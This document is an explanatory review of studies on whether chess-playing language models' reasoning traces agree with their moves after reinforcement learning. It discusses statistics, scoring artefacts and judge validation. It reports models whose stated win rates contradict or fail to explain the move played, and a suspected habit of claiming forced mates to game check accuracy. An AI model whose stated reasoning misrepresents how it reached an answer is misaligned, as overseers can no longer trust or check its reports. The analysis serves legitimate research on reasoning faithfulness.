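Kim and colleagues took models that had already learned the template and trained them further with GRPO for 300 steps on 50,000 Lichess puzzles. At each step, the model wrote eight responses to each of 128 positions, or about 307,000 responses over the whole run.

The reward had one part for the format and one for the move. To score the move, a small neural network estimated the player's chance of winning after it, as a number between 0 and 1, so a decent second-best move still received some reward. Kim and colleagues preferred this graded reward to a simple right-or-wrong signal because Hwang and colleagues had found that it helps training converge. The win rates in the traces were estimates of much the same quantity, but the training never compared the two, so a model could receive a reward of 0.9 for playing a move that its trace had given a 20 per cent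 chance of winning.

The two main models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, were open models with 8 billion parameters each. DeepSeek made the second by training a Llama model on the outputs of its larger R1 model.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B, SFT only | Qwen3-8B, SFT + GRPO | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SFT only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SFT + GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.212 | 0.534 | 0.215 | 0.541 |
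| Elo rating | 1160 | 1670 | 996 | 1670 |
| Logic consistency | 0.961 | 0.721 | 0.978 | 0.312 |
| Win-rate error | 0.310 | 0.452 | 0.346 | 0.732 |
| Principal-variation overlap | 0.323 | 0.183 | 0.341 | 0.330 |
| Candidate coverage | 0.207 | 0.302 | 0.226 | 0.385 |
| Capture accuracy | 0.399 | 0.215 | 0.463 | 0.120 |
| Check accuracy | 0.651 | 0.936 | 0.677 | 0.441 |
| Distinct candidates | 2.19 | 1.65 | 2.63 | 2.39 |

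Accuracy more than doubled in both models, and their Elo ratings (the usual measure of playing strength in chess) rose by 510 and 674 points. But the share of positions where the models failed the consistency test also rose, from about 4 per cent to 28 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from about 2 per cent to 69 per cent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The traces were already poor before reinforcement learning. After SFT alone, the two models' claimed win rates differed from the engine's by an average of 31 and 35 percentage points, and both models described fewer than half of the captures correctly. Their moves still matched their stated reasoning, because they almost always played the move to which they had given the highest win rate. Reinforcement learning made the estimates even worse.

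The fall in consistency looks steeper still when compared with chance. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B named an average of 1.65 candidate moves per trace. If every trace named at least one, a model that picked at random among its own candidates would be consistent at least 61 per cent of the time, so Qwen3-8B's 72 per cent is not far above guessing. Before reinforcement learning, the minimum for random picking was about 46 per cent, and the model scored 96 per cent.

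R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 31 per cent, below the floor of about 42 per cent expected from random choice, so random choice can't explain the result. Kim and colleagues interpret the score as meaning that nearly 70 per cent of the model's predictions contradict its own win-rate analysis. But they also observe that models trained this way often give almost the same win rate to every move or leave the win rates out, so some of the 69 per cent are probably traces with nothing to contradict. The win-rate error also supports this explanation, since it averaged 73 points for this model, while a trace that claimed 50 per cent for every move could be at most 50 points out.

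### An uneven decline

Both models considered more of the engine's top moves after reinforcement learning, as one would expect of better players. R1-Distill-Llama-8B predicted continuations about as well as before. Check accuracy rose sharply in one model and fell in the other.

The rise in Qwen3-8B's check accuracy may be less impressive than it looks. Sample traces from models trained with SFT and GRPO show a habit that Kim and colleagues summarise as giving check and claiming a forced mate. In one position the model claimed that both the queen capture Qxf6+ and the rook check Rg8+ forced mate in ten moves. It gave nearly identical analysis for each and preferred the queen move, although the rook move was stronger. In another position it listed the check Rf1+ twice as its top candidate, with the same continuation both times. Check accuracy covers only moves that do give check, so a model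 with this habit can score well without reading the board any better. Training would also reward the habit if checks are often the right answer in tactical puzzles.

Kim and colleagues treat the drop in Qwen3-8B's distinct candidates as a sign of reward gaming. That seems doubtful for this run because the reward ignored the trace, so the model gained nothing by repeating a candidate. A simpler explanation is that nothing in the reward preserved the comparison of moves that SFT had taught. GRPO did penalize drift from a reference copy, but with a coefficient of only 0.001.

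The reward is a more likely cause of the drop in consistency than the change in training material. SFT used positions from a general database and reinforcement learning used tactical puzzles, but in a control where Kim and colleagues trained on the same puzzles with an added reward for the claims in the trace, consistency stayed at about 98 per cent in both models.

### Smaller models

The same treatment had a more extreme effect on two smaller Qwen3 models.

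| Measure | Qwen3-4B, SFT only | Qwen3-4B, SFT + GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B, SFT only | Qwen3-1.7B, SFT + GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.164 | 0.546 | 0.128 | 0.514 |
| Logic consistency | 0.964 | 0.0 | 0.929 | 0.001 |
| Win-rate error | 0.363 | 1.0 | 0.446 | 0.999 |
| Principal-variation overlap | 0.297 | 0.321 | 0.241 | 0.006 |
| Candidate coverage | 0.183 | 0.410 | 0.201 | 0.199 |
| Capture accuracy | 0.369 | 0.072 | 0.030 | 0.067 |
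| Distinct candidates | 2.07 | 2.75 | 2.66 | 1.07 |

The 4B model found the best move slightly more often than the 8B model, 54.6 per cent of the time against 53.4, but its consistency was zero. Its traces covered more moves than before, including more of the engine's top moves, and predicted continuations a little better, but they failed on win rates and captures. An error of exactly 1.0 is also the penalty for a missing win rate, so the zeros do not necessarily indicate contradictions. The 1.7B model's traces shrank in almost every respect, to barely more than one candidate move each, and their continuations almost never matched the engine's.

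Kim and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more susceptible, partly because their traces deteriorated sooner. They report that the win-rate error passed 0.90 by step 80 in the 1.7B model, step 100 in the 4B model and step 200 in the 8B model. The 8B result is hard to reconcile with their results table, which gives that model an error of 0.452 after GRPO. Both figures can be right if the table describes an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training). In that case, the 8B model also collapsed, and the table gives its error from before the collapse was at its worst.

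Another comparison suggests that the template contributed little to finding the move. When Kim and colleagues applied GRPO without SFT, Qwen3-8B reached 50.7 per cent accuracy, against 53.4 with the template. The 4B model reached 52.6 against 54.6, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B 53.9 against 54.1. Training these three models to list candidates, continuations and win rates therefore added less than three percentage points. Only the 1.7B model needed the SFT stage, because without it the model never produced a correctly formatted answer.

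### Room to reason

If the content of the trace mattered much to the move, we might expect a model with more room for its trace to play better. Kim and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, again without SFT, by changing only its maximum output length, which they set to 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model often wrote long traces that listed the legal moves one by one without analysing them. With 1,024, its traces settled at about 200 tokens and accuracy was similar. With 512, training did not converge, although 200-token traces would have fitted. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum amount of space to find successful approaches. If so, the extra room matters during training, even though the finished model hardly uses it.

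Within each model, longer traces ended in the wrong move more often. Under the 2,048-token limit, traces of 256 to 512 tokens ended in the right move 86 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for traces of more than 1,024 tokens. The rank correlation between length and accuracy was −0.44 under that limit and −0.36 under the 1,024-token limit.

Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the longer traces reflect confusion rather than deeper thought. Another possible explanation is that hard positions lead to both long traces and wrong moves, in which case the extra writing need not cause the errors. Some long outputs also fail because the model gets stuck repeating itself. In one sample, a model trained with GRPO alone named two plausible captures and checks, Rxd8 and Rd1+, then repeated the same paragraph without choosing between them until the output ended with no answer.

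The comparison between limits is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers controlled the limit. It shows that two versions of the same model can write very different traces but still play about equally well. It does not measure consistency, because these traces do not follow the template.

Slight evidence suggests that free-form traces also get worse as training continues. Three LLM judges scored the GRPO-only traces from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, but not for agreement with the move. For both 8B models, the most accurate checkpoint had a slightly lower average score than an earlier one. The averages were 2.58 against 2.61 for Qwen3-8B, a negligible difference, and 2.27 against 2.41 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

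### Single best moves and lines of play

Dionisopoulos and colleagues varied the earlier supervised training. Their base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had very little knowledge of chess. When prompted for a move without a list of legal ones, it gave a legal move only 8 per cent of the time.

Two of the datasets they built matter most here, and neither contains any prose. In the best-move dataset, the model sees a board and must immediately reply with the engine's preferred move, written as a starting square and a destination, such as f4g2. Each example therefore gives the model about four tokens of text to learn from. In the best-line dataset, the model must write out the best play for both sides over four to six half-moves, followed by the resulting change in the engine's evaluation. One example reads "e8c8 f3d2 h5g6 d1e1 g6c2 d2c4" and ends with a loss of 21 centipawns.

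According to Dionisopoulos and colleagues, training on the best-move data teaches a model a policy, which is a direct mapping from a position to a move. Training on the best-line data also teaches it how the position changes as each side moves and what the final position is worth.

The researchers first compared datasets in small runs, with 15 million tokens of SFT, then scaled up the two most promising recipes to 60 million tokens each. The scaled recipes added modest amounts of other material to the best moves or best lines. This material included worked answers from a larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which the researchers kept only if they were good enough. These answers gave the model being trained examples of reasoning inside tags. The added material also included factual questions about the board and programmatically written accounts of a search through possible moves.

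The model then went through reinforcement learning on four tasks: playing the best move on a board, picking the best of five given moves, picking the worst of five, and listing all the legal moves of one piece. The rewards depended on the answers. The algorithm was a variant of GRPO without the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

### What the judge scored

These traces have no template, so Dionisopoulos and colleagues used an LLM judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. For 400 positions where the task was to play the best move, the judge scored each trace from 1 to 10 on efficacy, efficiency and faithfulness (the researchers' word for consistency). They told the judge to ignore whether the statements about the board were true.

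The paper shows the faithfulness scores separately only in bar charts. Its tables give the average of all three scores, which it calls reasoning quality. In the table below, each cell gives the value after SFT, then after reinforcement learning. The move rank runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best.

| SFT data | SFT tokens | Reasoning quality | Moves named in the trace that are legal | Legal moves played | Average move rank |
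|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 15 million | 4.6 → 2.1 | 41% → 86% | 44% → 93% | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| Best lines | 15 million | 4.2 → 2.4 | 38% → 68% | 48% → 85% | 0.62 → 0.63 |
| Best moves, wider mix | 15 million | 4.7 → 2.4 | 53% → 80% | 60% → 90% | 0.60 → 0.71 |
| Best lines, wider mix | 15 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 44% → 80% | 51% → 89% | 0.60 → 0.64 |
| Best moves, wider mix | 60 million | 5.0 → 2.2 | 48% → 83% | 55% → 98% | 0.62 → 0.82 |
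| Best lines, wider mix | 60 million | 4.9 → 5.1 | 48% → 88% | 52% → 93% | 0.60 → 0.75 |
| Best moves, then best lines | 120 million | 5.1 → 4.8 | 47% → 90% | 54% → 98% | 0.58 → 0.83 |

In the scaled runs, reasoning quality fell from 5.0 to 2.2 after best-move training but changed little after best-line training, going from 4.9 to 5.1. That small increase is weak evidence of improvement, because an earlier version of the paper reported a decrease from 5.7 to 5.3 for the same run. The earlier version also reported a large drop after best-move training, from 5.7 to 2.2.

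An average of three scores could fall without any change in faithfulness. The best-move run's average of 2.2, though, is too low for a perfect faithfulness score. No score can be below 1, so even if the judge gave the other two qualities the minimum, faithfulness was at most about 4.7. Dionisopoulos and colleagues report that this model became unfaithful through reinforcement learning, while the models with multi-move training largely stayed faithful.

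The paper prints one of the model's traces, which the judge gave a faithfulness score of 1. The model first writes that it will check the possible moves and translate them into the required notation. It mentions moving the king or using the rooks, and suggests the king could safely go to f2. It adds that a king move requires careful consideration, then turns to the rooks and writes that one option could be activating them. The reasoning ends there. The model opens a second pair of reasoning tags, leaves it blank, and answers b2b3.

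The b2b3 trace fails differently from the templated traces. A model that rates one move at 62 per cent but plays another it rated at 55 has contradicted itself. The b2b3 trace reaches no conclusion that the answer could contradict, and it does not mention the move the model plays. Kim and colleagues' rule would score both traces zero.

The small runs make the benefit of best lines less certain. With 15 million tokens, reasoning quality was 2.4 after best-line training, hardly better than the 2.1 after best-move training, and only 3.1 after training on the wider mix of data. Reasoning quality fell in all nine of the small runs. If training on lines of play protects the reasoning trace, it seems to do so only with enough lines or after enough other training.

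After reinforcement learning, the small best-line model also played trivial moves 64 per cent of the time. These moves, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a rook back and forth, are often legal and seldom disastrous. Its average move rank barely changed. The low score for its traces may therefore reflect a model that defaulted to trivial moves instead of learning to find good ones. The scaled best-move model played much better moves, and only 12 per cent of its moves were trivial.

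Each recipe had one scaled run, on one base model, so chance could account for some of the difference. The 120-million-token run is some evidence against that. It started from the model that had received the scaled best-move training, then trained it on best-line data before applying reinforcement learning. Quality fell only from 5.1 to 4.8, and this model had the highest move rank of all. A model can therefore still avoid empty traces after best-move training if it then trains on enough lines of play.

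### Fewer false statements and less agreement

In the scaled best-move run, the share of legal moves among those named in the trace rose from 48 to 83 per cent, but the judge's scores for reasoning quality collapsed. Tracking only false statements would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from tracking only the judge's scores about whether reinforcement learning had improved the reasoning.

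Dionisopoulos and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick list every move that the trace names for the player, then used a chess engine to check whether each one was legal. A legal move can still be terrible or irrelevant to the answer. A vague trace also has few chances to be wrong, because it makes few claims. The b2b3 trace, for example, names just one definite move, the king to f2, so it scores 100 per cent if that move is legal.

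Reinforcement learning also pushed the model directly to learn which moves were legal, because the prompt did not list them and an illegal answer received little reward. The share of legal moves among its answers rose from 55 to 98 per cent. Dionisopoulos and colleagues consider the improvement in the traces a side effect of learning the legal moves, since the training did not reward truthful reasoning.

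In the other experiment, factual accuracy fell instead, with capture accuracy dropping by nearly half in Qwen3-8B and by about three quarters in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. But Kim and colleagues' prompt listed the legal moves, and a model can choose the right capture from that list without working out which piece is being captured. The two results are compatible if reinforcement learning makes the trace more accurate about facts the answer requires and lets its accuracy on other facts drift.

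### Had the model already chosen its move?

The best-move model improved without writing longer traces or resorting to trivial moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it had strong latent ability but a weak ability to reason in words. SFT had trained it to pick a good move directly from the board. When reinforcement learning then required it to write a trace before its move, it may have been trying to rationalise a move it had "already decided" on. The best-line model had practised following a position forward and judging the outcome, so it could write reasoning that was relevant to its choice.

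Strong chess doesn't require written reasoning. Dionisopoulos and colleagues point to a 270-million-parameter transformer from Google DeepMind that reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 by predicting directly from the position, with no search and no text. (The network that supplied Kim and colleagues' reward comes from the same work.) Dionisopoulos and colleagues also mention gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older language model with an estimated rating of about 1700 when it outputs only the next move. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, SFT on answers without traces raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt at every model size.

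*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, an online research post, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to solve easy chess puzzles by answering immediately. After each move, the model had to justify it, and an LLM judge with access to the rules scored the justification. The models got better at the puzzles, but their explanations did not improve and often gave invented reasons. Llama sometimes referred to pieces only by their squares, as in the moves it had learned to write.

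The experimenters caution that the long chess training damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess, and that models trained without ordinary instruction data lost it entirely. A model in that state might fail to describe its reasons even if it had access to them.

A second test in the same post is closer to the reinforcement learning in the chess papers. The experimenters invented a game on a four-by-four board in which a piece may capture only when it starts from certain "hot" squares. They trained both models on it with a version of GRPO and let them reason freely before each answer. Both models learned to play well without learning to state the rules or give correct reasons for their moves. gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know the rules. Neither model had first been trained on bare answers, so outcome-only reinforcement learning was enough to produce a skill that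 the models did not correctly explain.

That result supports one half of the explanation, that skill and verbal reasoning can diverge, but weakens the other half, that best-move data causes the divergence. Kim and colleagues' results weaken it too. Their SFT examples were full traces with candidate moves, continuations and evaluations, much like the best-line data, and consistency still fell. The base models and the amounts of data differ (10,000 examples is a small dataset), but practice at writing lines of play is evidently not enough by itself to keep reasoning and moves consistent.

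Latent skill alone also doesn't explain the difference between the two scaled models. The first move of every best line is the best move, so the best-line data also taught the direct answer. The combined run had the highest move rank, yet its traces still matched its moves. Strong intuition may make a trace unnecessary without making it disagree with the move. The difference must come from what each model learned to write in its traces, or from how reliably it learned to use them.

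The model probably settles more of its choice before the trace in some positions than in others. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred after SFT. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never played, but it sometimes reinforced wrong ones. It is natural to describe the trace on easy puzzles as an explanation added to a decision already made, but that description is less obviously right for moves the model had to discover.

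In Kim and colleagues' own models, the reasoning and the move were not completely separate either. When they reordered the win rates in traces from models trained with SFT and GRPO, the move changed in 41.5 per cent of positions. Most moves stayed the same, as one would expect if the model had mostly chosen without those numbers, but none would have changed if the trace had no effect.

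## How can a real decline be told from an artefact of the scoring?

Consistency fell in all four chess models that Kim and colleagues trained on the move alone, but the published averages combine several ways of failing the test. A model may play a move that its own trace rated below another. It may also leave out the win rates or give every candidate the same one, in which case the move can't contradict the trace's ranking because there isn't one.

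### Missing win rates

When a trace names a candidate move without a win rate, Kim and colleagues' program records an error of 100 percentage points, the largest possible. It counts a missing pawn score as an error of 10 pawns and a missing continuation as zero overlap. If the program averaged only over the claims a trace makes, a model could improve its score by leaving out the estimates it was likely to get wrong.

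The penalty prevents that, but it makes the average hard to interpret. In the hand-scored example, a trace rated moves A, B and C at 62, 55 and 48 per cent, and the engine gave them 70, 52 and 50, so the error was 4.3 points. If the model had left out the figure for C, the error would have been (8 + 3 + 100) / 3 = 37 points. The absurd trace, which rated the same moves at 20, 95 and 35, had an error of 36. So a nearly accurate trace with one number missing scores slightly worse than a trace in which every number is badly wrong. An uninformed guess of 50 per cent for C would have reduced the error from 37 points to 3.7.

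After GRPO, Qwen3-4B had a win-rate error of 1.0 and a consistency of 0.0. A stated win rate can hardly ever be off by 100 percentage points, since the model would have to give a certain win a 0% chance or a lost position a 100% chance. An average error of 1.0 therefore implies that the program found almost no win rates in the traces, although they still named candidate moves. Kim and colleagues do not publish a count of missing claims, so this is an inference, but the consistency of 0.0 seems to result from missing win rates rather than a contradiction in every position. The missing win rates still make the reasoning harder to check.

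A program can also miss a claim that the model has made in different words. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) separately counts a similar failure, in which the output lacks the answer line the scorer looks for. The paper reports that one model failed in this way on 70 per cent of its Greek outputs, although its traces were present and in the right language. Some training on the format cut the figure to 26 per cent.

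### Do 70 per cent of the moves contradict the trace?

R1-Distill-Llama-8B failed the consistency test in 68.8 per cent of positions, and Kim and colleagues describe these failures as contradictions. The win-rate error gives a rough way to check how many of those failures could be omissions. If a share $q$ of the win rates is missing and the rest are wrong by $e$ points on average, the reported error is

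$$E = 100q + (1 - q)e, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{E - e}{100 - e}$$

For this model $E$ is 73.2. Nobody outside the project knows $e$, but we can try several values. For the table, we assume that each trace gives either all of its win rates or none, and that a trace that gives none fails.

| Assumed error of the stated win rates | Win rates missing | Failures left over for contradictions and ties |
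|---|---|---|
| 34.6 points, the same as after SFT | 59% | 10% of positions |
| 50 points | 46% | 22% of positions |
| 73.2 points | 0% | 69% of positions |

Only the last row supports the paper's statement, and it requires the stated win rates to be wrong by 73 points on average. Errors that large are possible if the model claims near-certain victory for losing moves, as it does in some sample traces. But the model also found the best move in 54 per cent of positions, and in a tactical puzzle a high win rate for the best move is usually close to correct. The 70 per cent is better read as an upper limit on the rate of contradiction. The true rate could be much lower, but it cannot be calculated from these averages.

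For Qwen3-8B, whose error after SFT was 31.0 points, the same calculation gives 21 per cent missing and 7 per cent left over. The total failure rate before reinforcement learning was 4 per cent, so most of this model's decline could also be omission.

Ties can also affect the score, because the definition of logic consistency does not specify how to score them. Suppose a trace gives two checking moves the same top value, 99.99 per cent. A program that keeps the first of the highest values will pass the model only if it plays the move it listed first. A program that requires the played move to have a strictly higher value than every other move will fail both, and one that accepts any of the highest values will pass both.

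### Passing without a comparison

Scores can also be too high, because a model can raise its consistency by rating only the move it plays.

Adding a win rate, even a wrong one, to each of Qwen3-1.7B's traces could have raised its consistency score from almost zero to almost one without any comparison between moves. After GRPO, the model named an average of 1.07 distinct candidates per trace, and its consistency was 0.001, with a win-rate error of 0.999. If every trace named at least one candidate, at least 93 per cent named exactly one. Those traces would have passed if they had given a win rate for that move and the model had then played it.

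Qwen3-8B's 72 per cent may include many such passes. Its average of 1.65 candidates would fit a model that names one move in 60 of every 100 positions and about 2.6 moves in the other 40. If all 60 single-move traces passed, only 12 of the other 40 would need to pass for an overall score of 72 per cent. Consistency among the traces that compared moves would then be 30 per cent, which is below chance. This split is hypothetical, but the published figures do not rule it out. Researchers should therefore report the number of distinct candidates and also a second consistency score that covers only traces giving at least two moves different win rates.

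### The choice of checkpoint

A training run produces many checkpoints, and a results table usually covers one of them. Kim and colleagues do not state which checkpoint they used for their main table. A difference in checkpoints could explain why Qwen3-8B's win-rate error is 0.452 there but above 0.90 in their appendix.

If the stated win rates were still wrong by 31 points on average, an overall error of 90 would mean that about 86 per cent of them were missing, so at most about 14 per cent of traces could pass the consistency test. One could then describe the same training as lowering consistency from 96 per cent to either 72 per cent or less than 15 per cent. Alternatively, the two figures may come from different runs, or one of them may be a mistake.

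This also weakens the comparison between model sizes. Qwen3-8B scored 72 per cent and Qwen3-4B scored zero, possibly only because the smaller model was further into the same collapse when the researchers measured it. A fairer comparison is the number of steps each model took to pass a fixed level of error.

Choosing the most accurate checkpoint does not solve the problem, because once accuracy levels off, a difference of a point or less can decide the choice while the traces may still be changing quickly. Plotting every score over the whole run avoids having to choose. If a table needs a single checkpoint, the researchers can fix the selection rule in advance and apply it to a validation set. Kim and colleagues had a validation set of 1,000 puzzles, separate from the 1,000 for testing.

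### Comparison at matched accuracy

When a model plays better, more of its traces end in the right move. Those traces may be more or less consistent than traces that end in the wrong move, so overall consistency can change just because accuracy has changed. Comparing two models of equal accuracy removes most of this effect.

Kim and colleagues compared models trained with GRPO alone to models that also received a reward for correct claims in the trace. They paired the most accurate GRPO-only checkpoint with a checkpoint of the other model that had about the same accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the GRPO-only checkpoint was 50.7 per cent accurate and the other 50.5 per cent, and three LLM judges gave their traces average scores of 2.58 and 3.42 out of 5. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, both checkpoints were 53.9 per cent accurate and the scores were 2.27 and 3.27.

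The comparison is not entirely fair even at equal accuracy, and part of the gap probably reflects the format. The judges' instructions for clarity favoured named moves, continuations, centipawn evaluations and win rates. That list closely matches the template, which the GRPO-only models had never learned. The judges were also told not to assess whether the evaluations were numerically accurate. For Qwen3-8B, clarity rose by 1.32 points, while relevance, which depends more on choosing sensible moves, rose by only 0.36.

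The main results allow a cleaner comparison, because accuracy was nearly equal. With the template in both cases, Qwen3-8B reached 53.4 per cent accuracy with the reward for the move alone and 53.6 per cent with the added reward, but its consistency was 72 per cent with the move reward alone and 98 per cent with the added reward. Better play therefore does not by itself lower consistency.

The SFT model, at 21 per cent accuracy, and the same model after reinforcement learning are not matched in this way. Comparing them only on positions where both play the same move is a partial substitute.

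### How much could be chance?

The test positions are a sample, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent items, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 positions, Qwen3-8B's consistency of 0.961 before reinforcement learning has a standard error of 0.0061, and its 0.721 afterwards has one of 0.0142. The standard error of the difference is

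$$\sqrt{0.0061^2 + 0.0142^2} \approx 0.0154$$

and the 95 per cent interval is 0.240 ± 1.96 × 0.0154, or about 0.21 to 0.27. Chance in the selection of positions cannot explain a fall of that size.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B's consistency was 0.978 after SFT and 0.985 with the added reward. By the same formula, the interval for this small gain runs from about −0.005 to 0.019, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

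Miller recommends taking the difference on each item when both models answer the same items, because variation in item difficulty then partly cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining this pairing with averaging over repeated answers can detect differences several times smaller. For the large fall in consistency, pairing would only narrow the interval from ±3.0 to ±2.6 points, even if every position that failed before training also failed afterwards.

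The formula also assumes the items are independent, but positions from the same puzzle are not. A Lichess puzzle is a sequence of moves from one starting position, and Kim and colleagues split each sequence into several examples. In one puzzle, the solver moves a bishop from a2 to e6 and then gives checkmate with the queen. Almost every piece stands on the same square in both positions, so a model that misreads the board in the first will probably misread it in the second.

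An older count on Lichess' *Puzzle themes* page found that about 89 per cent of puzzles needed two or more moves, with an average of at least 2.3. A thousand puzzles would then give about 2,300 positions to solve. Treating them all as independent would narrow the interval for the fall in consistency to about 0.22 to 0.26. But if positions from the same puzzle always passed or failed together, the 2,300 would contain only about as much information as 1,000 independent positions, and the interval would be roughly the original 0.21 to 0.27.

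The truth probably lies between the two, and Miller's clustered standard error estimates where:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions, and $D_c$ is the sum, over puzzle $c$'s positions, of each score minus the overall average. The standard error grows when scores from the same puzzle tend to fall on the same side of the average, because their differences then add up instead of cancelling. In Miller's examples, the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on one reading test and by 3 on another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles related items differently, by resampling whole questions together with all their variants.

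### Variation between training runs

Even a correct interval of this kind describes only the two checkpoints the researchers tested. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the responses the model samples, so a second run with a different random seed would produce a different model. Testing more positions does not reduce the uncertainty this randomness causes.

The amount of variation between training seeds differs from project to project. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained one configuration three times and found that accuracy differed more between seeds than between any of the data or training recipes it compared, though the language and length of the traces barely changed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models by reinforcement learning with three seeds. The standard deviation in accuracy was below half a point for the 32-billion-parameter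 model and about 0.7 to 1 point for the 7-billion-parameter one, much smaller than the effects under study. *SD-Search* (2026) used five seeds and found that a model trained by SFT was only slightly more stable than two trained by reinforcement learning.

A standard deviation of one point would be too small to explain a fall of 24 points. But these figures are mostly for accuracy, and consistency may vary more between runs if it collapses suddenly once a model stops writing win rates. Two runs with nearly equal accuracy could then have very different consistency at step 150 because the collapse came earlier in one of them. The fall in consistency across all four models is better evidence of a real effect than the narrow interval for any one of them, although it doesn't show how large the fall would be in a repeat run.

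### Checking the judge

Free-form traces need a judge, and changing the judge can change the score more than training does. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and obtained faithfulness rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. For one model, two of the classifiers differed by 30.6 percentage points. The simplest classifier searched for set phrases and counted a trace as unfaithful if it found none, which is another instance of the problem of missing claims.

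Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its scores with a person's. To check their judge's 1-to-10 scores, Dionisopoulos and colleagues had two experts from their own team grade traces without knowing which model had written them. The judge's faithfulness scores correlated at 0.68 with the first expert's, over 96 traces, and at 0.43 with the second's, over 73. For efficacy the correlations were 0.41 and 0.24, and for efficiency 0.31 and 0.34. The judge was therefore most reliable on faithfulness, the agreement between trace and move, and less reliable on the other two qualities in the "reasoning quality" average.

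All six correlations are statistically significant, but this shows only that the judge's scores are probably related to the experts'. A correlation of 0.43 means the judge's scores account for about 18 per cent of the variation in the expert's. The paper doesn't report how well the two experts agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the judge.

Random errors of this kind matter less for averages. On a scale from 1 to 10, the standard deviation can be at most about 4.5, so the difference between two averages, each over 400 traces, has a margin of error of at most about ±0.6. The fall from 5.0 to 2.2 after best-move training is far outside that margin, but the rise from 4.9 to 5.1 after best-line training could be random error.

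Averaging scores does not remove a systematic bias. Kim and colleagues adapted their judging method from earlier work on chess commentary. They say that work showed the method to align with human judgements, but their own judges did not score whether the trace matched the move. The judges also scored repetitive prose very differently. GPT-4o gave the Qwen3-8B traces an average fluency score of 3.66, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same traces 2.27. If training makes a model more repetitive, the measured decline will depend on the judge, even when both judges rank the traces in much the same order.

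*C2-Faith* (2026) tests judges on traces with planted flaws, made by replacing a step with one that does not follow or by deleting steps. The judges systematically overrated the completeness of traces with missing steps, and the best judge for one task was not always the best for another. To run a similar test for chess, researchers could take traces with a clear conclusion, replace the final move with a different candidate, and count how often the judge flags the mismatch.

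### A procedure for checking a decline

1. Choose the held-out positions before training and score every checkpoint on the same ones, with the same program or judge.
2. Sort the results into separate counts: the trace rates another move above the one played, the top moves tie, win rates are missing, the trace rates only one move, or the trace never mentions the move played. Report the number of distinct candidates too.
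3. Read a sample of the traces with missing claims, in case the model has only changed its wording.
4. Compare models at matched accuracy, or on positions where they play the same move.
5. Calculate intervals from paired differences, keeping positions from the same puzzle together. Score one model twice as a control, since *evalci* (2026) warns that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.
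6. Repeat the training with several seeds and publish the result of each run.

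## How is agreement measured when the reasoning is free text?

Most reasoning traces don't follow a template like the one in Kim and colleagues' chess experiments, so a person or another language model has to read each one and decide which answer it supports. Some tests hide the answer and ask the reader to infer it from the trace. Others show the reader both and ask whether they are consistent.

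### Recovering a move from its explanation

Angelina Parfenova's *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* measures recoverability, which is whether a reader can infer a model's move from its explanation after explicit mentions of the move are removed.

The study uses 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess, with difficulty ratings from 500 to 2000. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini chose a move in each position and explained it in three styles: briefly, as a calculation, and as a teacher would. A program then masked each explanation by deleting move names such as Kc2 or e5e6 and other direct references to the move. A second model, called the decoder, received the position and the masked text and had to name the chosen move.

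Parfenova scored the decoder against two targets, the move GPT-4.1-mini had generated and the puzzle's correct solution. When GPT-4.1-mini also served as the decoder, it recovered the generated move in 38 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the style, and the correct move in 6 to 9 per cent. Only the generated move matters for consistency, because an explanation that leads the decoder to a bad move still agrees with the model's answer if the model chose that move. The rate for correct moves is low mostly because GPT-4.1-mini played poorly. It solved at most 10 per cent of the puzzles, and between 42 and 59 per cent of its moves were legal.

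The 38 to 40 per cent figure is hard to interpret because GPT-4.1-mini was decoding its own explanations. Given the same board again, it might have picked the same move without the text. Parfenova did not test this decoder with the board alone. From the same masked explanations, Llama-3.3-70B recovered only 7 to 8 per cent of the generated moves and Qwen3-32B only 6 to 10 per cent.

Parfenova did run controls for those two decoders on 50 of the puzzles, with three explanations per puzzle, or about 150 attempts per condition. The table shows the share of generated moves each decoder recovered.

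| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Board and another puzzle's explanation | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and strictly masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and maximally masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

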